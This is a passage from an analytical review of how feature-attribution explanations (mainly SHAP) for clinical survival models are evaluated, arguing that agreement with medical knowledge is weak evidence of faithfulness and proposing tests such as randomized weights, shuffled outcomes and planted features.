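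*Risk stratification for adjuvant radiotherapy in pathologic T3N0 rectal cancer* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a DeepSurv model trained on 1,411 registry patients whose tumour had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall but not reached the lymph nodes. The most influential of the model's nine inputs was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel tumours release into the blood, followed by age, sex and marital status. Huang and colleagues argue that CEA's top rank is biologically plausible and cite studies that link it to relapse, but they offer no such argument for marital status.

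Marital status may well belong on the list. In a Cox model that Huang and colleagues fitted to the same registry patients, unmarried patients had a 46% higher hazard (confidence interval 16% to 83%). Married patients may see a doctor sooner or have more help at home. Leaving marital status out of the explanation would make it less faithful. But the researchers want doctors to use the network's risk groups when deciding who gets radiotherapy after surgery, and two patients with identical tumours could fall into different groups because one is married. A doctor would want to know that, and noting that CEA is plausible does not prompt anyone to ask about the effect of marital status.

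Checking only the top of a ranking can also miss an important marker that is ranked too low. Tumour size ranks below marital status in this network. Only two of the 1,411 registry patients are recorded as having a tumour of 5 cm or more, compared with 59 of the 118 patients from a Chinese hospital on whom Huang and colleagues tested the network. This gap suggests a coding error in the registry data. Whatever its cause, a feature that is the same for 99.9% of patients must have a mean absolute SHAP value close to zero, even if large tumours are very dangerous. The network also had only two recorded examples of large tumours to learn from before it was tested on a hospital where half the patients had them.

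The network also predicted poorly for registry patients it had not seen, with a C-index of 0.600 compared with 0.720 on the training patients. The Cox model reached 0.596 on the same held-out patients. On the Chinese patients, the network's C-index was 0.711, with a wide confidence interval. CEA can therefore rank first even in a network that predicts barely better than a Cox model.

### Inputs that already had a link to survival

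A ranking can contain only the features researchers gave the model. Huang and colleagues chose their nine features partly for clinical relevance. In *Explainable AI–based prognostication of patients with resectable colorectal liver metastases*, Kumar, Drejian and colleagues (2026) studied 350 patients in Oslo having their first operation for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They chose features statistically, keeping the nine of 18 candidates that were associated with survival in the 245 training patients when tested one at a time.

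They then trained six models, including a Cox model and DeepSurv, and computed SHAP values. The same four features came top in both of these models:

- the ASA score, an anaesthetist's grade of the patient's general health
- the part of the liver with the metastases (right lobe, left lobe or both)
- the location of the original tumour in the bowel
- the number of metastases

Two random rankings of nine features would have the same top four less than 1% of the time, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. But both models were trained on the same 245 patients, and with so little data DeepSurv may have learned something close to the Cox model. Both also predicted poorly for 88 patients from an earlier trial at the same hospital, with C-indices of 0.59 for the Cox model and 0.58 for DeepSurv.

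Kumar and colleagues write that the influential features are well-established prognostic factors, which supports the models' face validity. They name age, ASA score, CEA, number of metastases, disease outside the liver and the location of the original tumour. Three of these are among the top four features. The passage does not mention the fourth, the part of the liver affected.

Lobar distribution had an unexpected relationship with risk in the training data. Compared with patients who had metastases only in the right lobe, patients with metastases only in the left lobe had 1.78 times the hazard, and patients with metastases in both lobes had 1.71 times the hazard. One would expect patients with metastases in both lobes to have clearly the highest hazard, because they usually have more disease. The SHAP values for the Cox model also showed metastases in the left lobe raising the risk. This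 may be a chance result in a small group. A surgeon who reads "lobar distribution" in a ranking could miss the oddity, because they will probably think of spread to both lobes and find the feature sensible.

Kumar and colleagues interpret their ranking more cautiously than most, warning that SHAP importance is neither evidence of a causal relationship nor independent confirmation that a feature predicts survival.

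### A diagnosis from later in the stay

A feature that every specialist would accept can still be misleading if it was recorded after the moment of prediction. Bozhbanbayeva, Abilbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *A deep-learning approach to predict mortality in very-low-birth-weight infants*, trained DeepSurv on records from neonatal intensive care units in Kazakhstan. The 958 infants weighed no more than 1,500 grams at birth, and 244 died. The Boruta algorithm, which keeps a feature only if it is more useful to a random forest than shuffled copies of the features, selected 11 inputs, including birth weight, gestational age, oxygen saturation and four complications of prematurity.

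One of these complications is disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which clots form throughout the body and use up the substances that stop bleeding. It made a high contribution in the SHAP analysis, and neonatologists would agree that it signals a high risk of death.

However, the record has only a yes or a no for this diagnosis, and "yes" can mean that doctors confirmed it on admission or later in the stay. Bozhbanbayeva and colleagues therefore warn against treating its high contribution as predictive strength at baseline. They interpret the contribution as an association between death and a clotting disorder that develops over time.

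The warning matters for the web calculator the researchers built from the network. Suppose an infant arrives without the disorder, develops it on day 6 and dies on day 8. Her training record is marked "yes", and the network learns to associate "yes" with death. When a similar infant arrives at the hospital, the doctor enters "no" because she doesn't have the disorder yet. But in the training data, "no" meant that doctors had not recorded the disorder at any point in the stay, so the network's first prediction will tend to be too optimistic. The researchers advise doctors to run the calculator again after each new diagnosis, which corrects the prediction once the disorder has appeared but not the one made on admission.

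Diagnoses made later in the stay can also distort predictions for infants who die early. The inputs include necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that usually appears some weeks after birth. An infant who dies on day 3 has had little time to be diagnosed with it, so many infants who die early will be recorded as not having the disease. This may be one reason DeepSurv underestimated some infants' risk in the first week. Among test infants to whom it gave a risk of about 5% of dying by day 7, about 28% died. Bozhbanbayeva and colleagues attribute the poor fit to how quickly the condition of such infants changes in the first days.

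The C-index on the test infants was 0.86 for DeepSurv and 0.76 for the Cox model. Both models had the same inputs, so information from the future does not explain the gap between them, but it may have raised both figures. Retraining the network with only the diagnoses known on admission would show how much. The researchers say they did not have exact dates for some diagnoses.

SHAP may have described this network accurately. The network probably relies on the clotting disorder, which does kill infants. The error is in what "no" stands for, and neither a medical textbook nor a deletion test would reveal it.

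### Physicians who did not know the outcomes

Asking physicians has an advantage over searching the literature, because they can give their judgement before they know what the model relies on. Eight physicians at National Taiwan University Hospital gave their judgements this way for *Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting the Mortality* (2023). The model was a neural network that predicted a yes/no outcome, death within 30 days, and was trained on insurance claims from patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital. The check covered only one kind of input, the diagnosis codes.

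The researchers randomly selected 402 patients and, for each, took the visit with the cardiac arrest and up to four preceding visits. Two physicians read the diagnoses for each visit and rated the chance of death within 30 days from 1 (high) to 4 (very low). The physicians did not know the patients' outcomes or how well the network had performed. From the paper's description of their role, they also had no part in choosing the inputs.

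The physicians rated visits rather than diagnoses, so the researchers derived a ranking of diagnoses from the ratings. For each diagnosis, they took the share of visits rated 1 that included it and subtracted the share of visits rated 4 that included it. Acute respiratory failure, for example, ranked first because it appeared in 59.6% of the visits rated 1 and in none of those rated 4.

They analysed the network in the same way. They combined the SHAP values for the diagnoses in a visit into one number, called the visit high-impact if the number was above 0.25 and low-impact if below 0.10, and compared how often each diagnosis appeared in the two groups. The table shows the six diagnoses that ranked highest for the network when it used only the current visit.

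| Diagnosis | Share of high-impact visits | Share of low-impact visits | Difference in points | Physicians' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute respiratory failure | 62.4% | 1.1% | 61.3 | 1 |
| Sepsis | 36.8% | 0.8% | 36.1 | 3 |
| Pneumonia | 42.1% | 7.2% | 34.9 | 2 |
| Shock | 32.3% | 0.0% | 32.3 | 4 |
| Acute kidney injury | 14.3% | 0.4% | 13.9 | 5 |
| Urinary tract infection | 16.5% | 10.6% | 5.9 | 365 |

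The physicians' and the network's rankings have the same top five, with sepsis and pneumonia in reverse order. The top five also matched when the rankings took the earlier visits into account.

Simply counting diagnoses produces nearly the same list. Among visits followed by death within 30 days, the most frequent diagnoses were acute respiratory failure, sepsis, pneumonia and shock, with urinary tract infection fifth. A reader could therefore have found the top four without a neural network or SHAP, and most of the agreement may come from how common these serious illnesses are in the data. The researchers acknowledge that frequency affects their measure. Cardiac arrest came only seventh in the physicians' ranking because few visits had it as a recorded diagnosis.

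The disagreement over urinary tract infection is more informative than the agreement. The researchers suggest that the analysis gave a misleading result for the infection because it often occurs with dangerous illnesses. Of the patients with this diagnosis, 23% also had pneumonia, 19% acute respiratory failure and 12% sepsis. Yet they also conclude that their method can find vital diagnoses that clinical judgement misses, and by that standard the same kind of disagreement would be a success.

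The infection may rank sixth because its code raises the network's predicted risk, or the code may have no effect and rank high only because it appears in visits where respiratory failure has already made the combined SHAP value large. The ranking method can't distinguish these cases because it counts the diagnoses present in high-impact visits, not the ones that received the attribution. Removing the code from these visits and running the network again would settle the question. This would take minutes, since the percentages in the table imply that only 22 high-impact visits included the infection.

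The physicians' ratings also have some weaknesses. When two ratings of a visit differed by more than one point, two of the paper's authors decided, and the paper gives no figure for how often this happened. The insurance claims also leave out many secondary diagnoses, so the physicians judged incomplete records. But their ratings are still a fairer standard than a literature search by people who have already seen the SHAP plot.

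### Physicians who chose the inputs

In *Survival Meets Classification*, Khan, Shahid and Farooq (2026), who work for the medical software company CureMD, also relied on physicians. They trained random survival forests, not neural networks, to predict diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease and ischaemic heart disease a year ahead. Three physicians helped to design and select the features, choosing those they considered risk factors for each disease or signs of it. The same physicians later reviewed the top features that SHAP identified and "largely agreed" with them. Their earlier role in choosing the features made this agreement much more likely.

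Khan and colleagues do not describe any blinding or report how many features the physicians questioned, whether the three agreed with each other, or what would have counted as a failure. Because the panel had already approved every input, the ranking could not contain a feature that it found absurd. The physicians could still have objected to the order of the features or the direction of an effect, but a mildly surprising order is easy to accept. A harder test would have been to show the physicians the real ranking next to a shuffled one and ask which came from the model.

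Reviewers also see only a feature's name, not the data behind it. Khan and colleagues define anti-inflammatory painkillers by the drug-class code 6610 in their feature lists for high blood pressure and heart disease, but by 3940 in the list for kidney disease. In the list for diabetes, 3940 is the code for statins. This may be a misprint. If the data contain the same error, however, the forest for kidney disease uses statin prescriptions labelled as painkillers. A physician who saw painkillers in the ranking would have found them plausible, because painkillers of this kind are known to harm the kidneys.

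Khan and colleagues applied SHAP to the forest's yes/no answer, not to its survival curve. If the threshold for a "yes" is a risk of 50%, a feature that raises the risk from 10% to 40% gets no credit because the answer does not change. For each disease, they compared their ranking with the one from SurvSHAP, an older method (distinct from SurvSHAP(t)) that trains classifiers to imitate the survival model and explains those classifiers. In the comparison they discuss, four of the top five features were the same. This agreement is weak support for their ranking, because both methods use Shapley values and explain the same forest.

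### The same liver patients in two studies

Two of the studies in the table explain models of the same 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis in a Mayo Clinic trial. Both report agreement with the medical literature. Anokhina and colleagues found that albumin, bilirubin, fluid in the tissues (oedema) and fluid in the abdomen (ascites) drove the predictions of Dynamic-DeepHit and DySurv. They add that the roles of albumin and prothrombin time (a measure of how slowly blood clots) match those in the Mayo model, a Cox model that doctors have used for the disease since the 1980s. Its five features are age, bilirubin, albumin, prothrombin time and oedema.

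Nguyen and Guilloux found that bilirubin ranked first for Dynamic-DeepHit, followed by albumin and prothrombin time. They call this consistent with established clinical knowledge and cite a 1994 paper, which they also cite as a source of the data. The Mayo model was also developed from patients in this trial. A network that finds the same markers as earlier analyses of the same patients has learned what the data contain, but those analyses do not independently confirm its findings.

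Agreement was also easy to reach because Nguyen and Guilloux gave their models only seven features, including all five from the Mayo model. In a random ranking of the seven, the top three would all be Mayo features 29% of the time (10 of 35 cases), and at least two would be 86% of the time. Anokhina and colleagues used 18 features, so their match is less likely to be a coincidence.

The models differ in which of the known markers they use. In Nguyen and Guilloux's study, DySurv relied mainly on prothrombin time and bilirubin, together with age and oedema. CoxSig relied mostly on age and other fixed features and much less on the blood tests. Age is in the Mayo model, so all three explanations could be considered medically sound. Yet Nguyen and Guilloux describe only those of Dynamic-DeepHit and DySurv as clinically consistent, and suggest that CoxSig may have had trouble with the small number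 of visits, about 6.5 per patient. CoxSig also predicted worst on these patients, so their judgement of its explanation seems to reflect the model's accuracy as much as the explanation's medical content.

The two studies are hard to compare directly, even for the networks they share. Anokhina and colleagues explained survival probabilities, while Nguyen and Guilloux explained the expected time alive up to a horizon. The trained networks also performed differently. Dynamic-DeepHit predicted much better than DySurv in the first study, with C-indices of 0.94 and 0.85, but DySurv was slightly ahead in most comparisons in the second. When albumin ranks first in one study and bilirubin in the other, the cause could be the network, the features, the quantity explained or the method.

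The literature is even less useful for judging whether an explanation identifies the right visits as important. Doctors know that high bilirubin is a bad sign, but no textbook states how much weight a network should give to a value from two years ago. The two versions of DynSHAP disagreed about which visits mattered for Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions, yet both heat maps list the right markers, so both match the literature.

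Anokhina and colleagues call Landmark SHAP's results on the liver patients plausible but do not trust them. The method ignores the patients' earlier visits, which both networks use, and its attributions do not add up to the prediction minus the average. It also did worse than DynSHAP in the deletion test on these patients. The researchers leave a direct comparison with clinicians' judgement to future work.

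### Three explanations of one breast cancer cohort

The breast cancer data are the clearest example of models that predict about equally well while relying on different information. Nguyen and Guilloux trained the same three models on 3,253 patients from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who had about 20 measurements each of two tumour markers, CEA and CA 15-3. The other inputs were age, tumour stage, two receptor types and smoking history. Two of the models relied mainly on both markers, while DySurv relied mostly on CEA. The three models also relied on different periods of the follow-up.

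Both markers have an established link to prognosis in breast cancer, as Nguyen and Guilloux note. But they were the only inputs that changed over time, so any model that used the repeated measurements had to give weight to at least one of them. Comparison with the literature therefore cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Neither can predictive performance, which was moderate and similar for all three. Nguyen and Guilloux advise caution in interpreting these attributions.

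They did include one safeguard, adding smoking history as an uninformative feature so that a large attribution to it would be a warning sign. This is useful because it defines a bad result in advance, which none of the literature comparisons above do. But smoking was a poor choice, because the event in this study is death from any cause, and smokers die earlier of many causes. If a model gave smoking a large attribution, nobody could tell whether it had picked up noise or a real risk. A column of random numbers would have avoided this ambiguity.

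## Why agreement with medical knowledge does not show faithfulness

Most of the clinical studies above reported that their explanations matched existing medical knowledge. A match is evidence of faithfulness only if an unfaithful explanation would have been less likely to produce it. With hospital records, unfaithful explanations also match medical knowledge very often.

### Inputs that are already known markers

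Researchers usually give a network features that doctors consider relevant, so even a random ranking can look medically sound, as with the seven inputs for the liver patients. By contrast, if only six of a network's 20 inputs are established risk factors, a random ranking puts four or more of them in its top five 1.4% of the time. Reporting that the top features are established risk factors therefore means little unless readers know how many of the inputs were established risk factors.

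A wrong explanation can also agree with medical knowledge much more closely than a random one. Known markers became known because they are associated with death in patient records. A method that detects associations in the data will list these markers even if the network does not use those associations.

### Correlated features

In the creatinine and urea example, with a correlation of 0.8, conditional attribution gave urea a share although the network ignored it. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that even the sign of such a share can depend on the data. Suppose the network uses only feature B, through a function g(B), and the record also contains a feature R. As with urea, R changes the expected prediction only if it comes before B, so its conditional attribution is half of that change:

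½ · ( E[g(B) | R] − E[g(B)] ).

Suppose a network receives lactate and antibiotic use as inputs but predicts the log-hazard from lactate alone. One hospital gives the antibiotic only to severely ill patients, whose average predicted log-hazard is 0.6 above the overall mean. Another gives it to fairly healthy patients before planned operations, and their average is 0.6 below the mean. For patients who receive the antibiotic, its average conditional Shapley value is +0.3 in the first hospital and −0.3 in the second. Doctors in both hospitals would find the sign sensible because it fits the patients they give the drug to. Marginal attribution would correctly give the antibiotic zero in both.

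### A study for every ranking

The medical literature is large enough to support most feature rankings, and often either direction of an effect. Being overweight raises the risk of heart disease, but many studies have found that heavier patients live longer once they have heart failure. A researcher can therefore cite published studies whether the network attributes a lower or a higher risk to a high body mass index.

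Researchers can also accept two conflicting rankings. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) describes an earlier cancer study in which SHAP ranked the features differently for a linear model and a tree-based one. The researchers in that earlier study interpreted the two rankings as complementary perspectives. That interpretation may be right, but no pair of rankings could have counted against it.

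### The right test, used in another way

An explanation can name a feature the network uses and still mislead if the network uses it differently from a doctor. Laboratory tests are a clear example. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals within one year. It predicted whether each patient was alive three years later, a yes/no outcome rather than a survival time.

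For 233 of 272 laboratory tests (86%), simply having the test was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, while for the other 22, which are typical of routine check-ups (cholesterol tests, for example), they were more likely to live.

Agniel and colleagues then compared the result of each test with its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and the timing did better than the result for 118 of these (68%), including creatinine, urea, bilirubin, prothrombin time and the white blood cell count. The result did better for the other 56, including albumin and lactate, so creatinine would have been a more typical example than lactate for the invented network that relied on the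 number of tests.

Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well, so the time of a test can predict survival even when the result is normal. Among patients with a normal white cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with abnormally low counts and 91.4% of those with abnormally high counts survived that long.

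A network such as Dynamic-DeepHit receives test results, markers for missing values and the time between visits, so it can learn from whether and when a test was done as well as from its result. If an explanation lists "white blood cell count", a doctor will think of infection, but the network may be responding to the hour of the test or to the fact that someone ordered it.

The 68% does not estimate how often this happens in a survival network. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, and a network with dozens of inputs has other information about how ill a patient is. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. But the amount of data in a record does follow illness closely. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in ASA class 4 had about five times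 as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest, and almost seven times as many days with drug orders.

A network may also use one feature to correct another. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a fasting blood glucose test for diabetes. Breakfast is unrelated to whether he has the disease, but it raises his glucose. A good model therefore predicts a lower risk for the same glucose reading if he has eaten. Someone who believes that a regular breakfast prevents diabetes would see an explanation showing this effect as confirmation.

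### How far agreement should move a reader

Suppose that half of all explanations are faithful, and that 90% of the faithful ones and 70% of the unfaithful ones look plausible to a doctor. Of 200 explanations, 90 of the 100 faithful ones and 70 of the 100 unfaithful ones would then look plausible. Agreement with medical knowledge therefore raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 56% (90 of 160), and disagreement lowers it to 25% (10 of 40).

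All three inputs are assumptions, and the answer changes with them:

| Faithful beforehand | Plausible if faithful | Plausible if unfaithful | Faithful, given agreement | Faithful, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 84% | 57% |
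| 50% | 60% | 70% | 46% | 57% |

Agreement with medical knowledge multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful by the second column divided by the third, which is 9/7 in the first row. Agreement is strong evidence only when unfaithful explanations rarely look plausible, as in the fourth row. In the last row, the network has learned so many quirks of the hospital that faithful explanations often look implausible, so agreement is weak evidence against faithfulness.

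With the figures from the first row, five agreeing checks would raise the probability to 78% if they were independent. Several studies that apply SHAP to the same registry, or compare their results with papers based on that registry, are far from independent, so their agreement raises the probability by less.

Agreement with medical knowledge provides almost no evidence of faithfulness when researchers try several methods and report the most plausible result. If they try three independent methods, at least one will look plausible 97% of the time even when all three are unfaithful. Finding one plausible explanation then raises the probability of faithfulness only from 50% to 51%.

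It is crucial to know how often unfaithful explanations look plausible, but the evidence is indirect. On four of the five networks that Yeo and colleagues tested, the explanation that agreed best with organ failure scores did not do best in their main deletion test.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six language models, which are very different from survival networks, answer 150 questions from a US medical exam and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a listed concept from the question changed the answer for only 23.3% of the concepts. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one understates how much the models used it. Even so, most of the listed concepts were ordinary medical terms that would probably have satisfied a doctor.

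### Asthma and pneumonia

A faithful explanation can be valuable because it contradicts medical knowledge. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

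Another model in the project predicted less well but consisted of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the team asked the doctors about this rule, and they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals admitted patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

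The rule that asthma lowers risk was accurate for the records but dangerous as a guide to admission, because a hospital that followed it would have sent people with asthma home. The team used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. Nobody had found the asthma pattern in the neural networks, but the team assumed that these models had learned it too, and worried more about similar patterns that no one could see, for instance in pregnant women. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight.

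Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable additive model on 14,199 patients from the same project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these two effects have the same cause as the asthma effect.

If the project had explained a neural network with an attribution method and compared the result with a textbook, the finding that asthma lowers the risk would have contradicted the textbook. A researcher who trusted the textbook might have blamed the method and switched to another one that gave asthma the expected sign. A ranking by mean absolute attribution would have hidden the problem, because it would have listed asthma, a recognised risk factor, without a sign.

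Whether the pattern is an error also depends on what the model is used for. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under current care. It needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### In defence of plausibility checks

The main argument for plausibility checks is that they can reveal problems, as in the pneumonia project, where someone thought a rule looked wrong. In the first row of the table, disagreement lowers the probability of faithfulness by 25 points and agreement raises it by 6, so disagreement is much stronger evidence against faithfulness than agreement is for it. Disagreement doesn't show whether the fault lies in the explanation method, the network or the data, but a fault in any of them would be worth knowing about.

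Plausibility checks are particularly good at finding errors in the data. In the readable pneumonia model, the risk curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no heart rates in this range. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, which meant that it was normal or had not been measured. Urea was also zero for most patients, and the model lowered the risk of those whose urea had not been measured.

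Doctors would also notice many features that leak the outcome. If a network for predicting death in hospital ranks "referred to hospice" first, any doctor will see that it was recorded when death was already nearly certain. But doctors would miss a leak that makes medical sense, such as the newborns' clotting disorder, which could have been recorded days after admission.

Agreement can be strong evidence of faithfulness if it is unlikely to happen by chance. Lago and colleagues at the FDA tested two kinds of heat map on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion at a known position. The heat maps were meant to show which part of the image a lesion detector had used. Those from Ablation CAM overlapped with the lesions much more than those from Eigen CAM. A lesion with a radius of 5 mm fills a small part of a mammogram, so a heat map unrelated to the lesion would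 rarely overlap with it. A chance match with the top five of nine familiar blood tests is much more likely. Lago and colleagues also score plausibility separately from fidelity (their word for faithfulness), consistency and usefulness, so a good score on one does not count towards another.

*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a study of heart tracings, measures how well attributions cover the part of the tracing that diagnostic guidelines point to, but states that a high score does not prove faithfulness. It still defends comparing the scores of several methods. Since all of them explain the same network, any differences must come from the methods, and methods that disagree cannot all be equally faithful. But the method with the best score is the most faithful only if the network relies on the part of the tracing named in the guidelines. If the network relies on something else, that method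 may be the least faithful.

Doctors have little use for an explanation they cannot relate to anything medical, however faithful it is. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that what counts as a good explanation depends on who needs it and for what. An attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify a treatment needs to know about causes or about what would happen otherwise. Mattioli and Pelillo consider plausibility one of the requirements for a medical explanation, but they criticise evaluations that treat perceived plausibility as trust. A hospital can reasonably reject an implausible explanation as unhelpful, but it needs another kind of test to accept a plausible one as faithful.

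### Random weights

A simple test of an explanation method is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each explanation with the original. Plain gradients changed a great deal, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that ignores negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its output resembled an edge detector's, which outlines the shapes in an image without any training.

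Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input gave mixed results, which matters for medical rankings. The signs of their attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute values kept much of their order, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, which had not changed.

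An untrained network's explanation for a patient can look medically sensible. Suppose a linear network has random weights, and a feature's attribution is its weight times the patient's distance from the average in standard deviations. One patient's lactate is four standard deviations above average, and her age is half a standard deviation above. If the weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, lactate gets the larger absolute attribution 92% of the time. A doctor would also pick lactate, since it is her most abnormal value.

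Passing the test is weak evidence in favor of an attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the right answer, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed a modified version of the test. The paper concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer either method over the other.

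### Shuffled outcomes

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy in training, but did no better than chance on new images. Explanations of these networks should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels. With Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, the signs of the attributions changed, but the shape of a handwritten digit was still clearly visible. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such an image for a legitimate explanation.

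The label randomization check is easy to adapt to survival data. The researcher shuffles the outcomes among patients, keeping each follow-up time with its censoring status, then retrains the network and recomputes the feature ranking. If the known markers still rank highest, their presence in the original ranking was no evidence that the network had learned how they relate to survival. The researcher should also compare the sizes of the attributions before and after shuffling, because a network that stops training early on shuffled data will predict nearly the same risk for everyone, and the order of its tiny attributions may be meaningless.

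### Planted features

Researchers can also shuffle a single feature or add a false one, instead of shuffling the outcomes. González did this with 199 mutated protein fragments from tumours, 129 of which had triggered an immune response. Twelve kinds of model used seven features, chosen for their biological plausibility, to predict whether a fragment had triggered a response. The gene that the fragment came from received between 68.7% and 81.7% of the total SHAP value in the five kinds that give each category of a feature its own weight, including a neural network, but at most 3.7% in the six tree-based kinds.

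When González shuffled the genes among the fragments and retrained the five models, the shuffled column received practically the same share of the attribution as the real one in four of them, even though a biologist could easily believe that the gene matters. The data contained 173 genes for 199 fragments, so a model could use the gene almost as an identifier for each fragment. Leaving out the gene lowered the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two outcomes) only from 0.719 to 0.714. Leaving out the HLA type as well, which describes the molecule that presents the fragment to immune cells, lowered it to 0.629.

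SHAP may have described the five models correctly, although González calls this a failure of SHAP. The models assigned large weights to genes, and changing the gene changed their predictions. The shuffled column shows that a large attribution does not imply biological relevance. Hospital records contain similar features, such as postcodes, treating doctors and rare diagnosis codes, and a shuffled copy of each would show how much attribution it gets for having many categories.

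To test faithfulness, researchers need networks known to rely, or not to rely, on a planted feature. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For one group of networks, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a faint watermark. For a second group, half of the dogs and half of the cats did, and for a third, none did. The first group clearly used the watermark, because their area under the curve was 0.92 on images like those they were trained on but 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished cats from dogs.

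Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The watermark's presence in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether it had been linked to the animal in training explained at most 3%. A researcher who saw only the first group would have concluded that the methods had exposed the network's shortcut, but the other two groups show that the methods would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

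*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) also found that attributions can point to a false signal that the network does not use. The methods tested were ineffective at revealing a false signal that the user didn't already suspect, especially an inconspicuous one such as a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods. It compares explanations of networks trained with and without the false signal, so it also relies on a control group.

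These experiments used images, where a watermark has sharp edges that attract attributions. The results may not carry over to hospital records, where a planted column has no edges. Repeating the experiment with survival data would be simple. A researcher could train one network with an added column that tracks the time of death in the training patients, train a second with random values in that column, and check whether the explanation ranks the column at the top only for the first network.

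### Withheld markers and predictions made in advance

In the reverse experiment, the researcher trains a network that cannot see a real marker such as creatinine, for instance by setting it to the same value for every patient before it reaches the first layer. The explanation method still receives the full record. If the aim is to describe the network, any attribution to creatinine is an error. Marginal attribution avoids this error by design, but conditional attribution will give creatinine some credit through its correlation with urea. If a literature search supports this network's ranking as readily as the ranking from a network that does use creatinine, the search cannot show whether a network uses creatinine.

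Comparisons with medical knowledge are also more informative if researchers write down their expectations before they see the ranking. They can list the markers that should appear in the top five and the direction of each effect, calculate how often a random ranking would do as well, and say what result would count as a failure. In the invented network with 20 inputs, finding four of six markers named in advance in the top five would be much better than chance. But a method that reflects associations in the data instead of the network could produce the same result.

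Expectations are even more useful when rival accounts differ on them. Clark and colleagues set out the predictions of four accounts, including one in which attributions follow what the network has learned and another in which they follow whatever stands out in the image. If a network seems to rely on the white cell count, it may be using the result or the timing of the test. Editing one and leaving the other unchanged, as with lactate in the pneumonia example, would show which account is right.

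Writing down the expected direction of each effect would also have changed the study of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. A prediction that metastases in both lobes carry the highest risk would have failed, and the researchers would have had to explain why they treated a ranking with "lobar distribution" near the top as support for their model.

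## Experiments on how clinicians respond to explanations

A plausible but unfaithful explanation does harm only if somebody acts on it. To test whether clinicians do so, researchers give them a model's prediction with or without an explanation and compare their decisions. The experiments below concerned diagnoses, drug doses and yes/no predictions. None gave clinicians a survival curve, so they can't show how clinicians interpret an attribution that changes over follow-up.

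### A biased model with a revealing heat map

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were heat maps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

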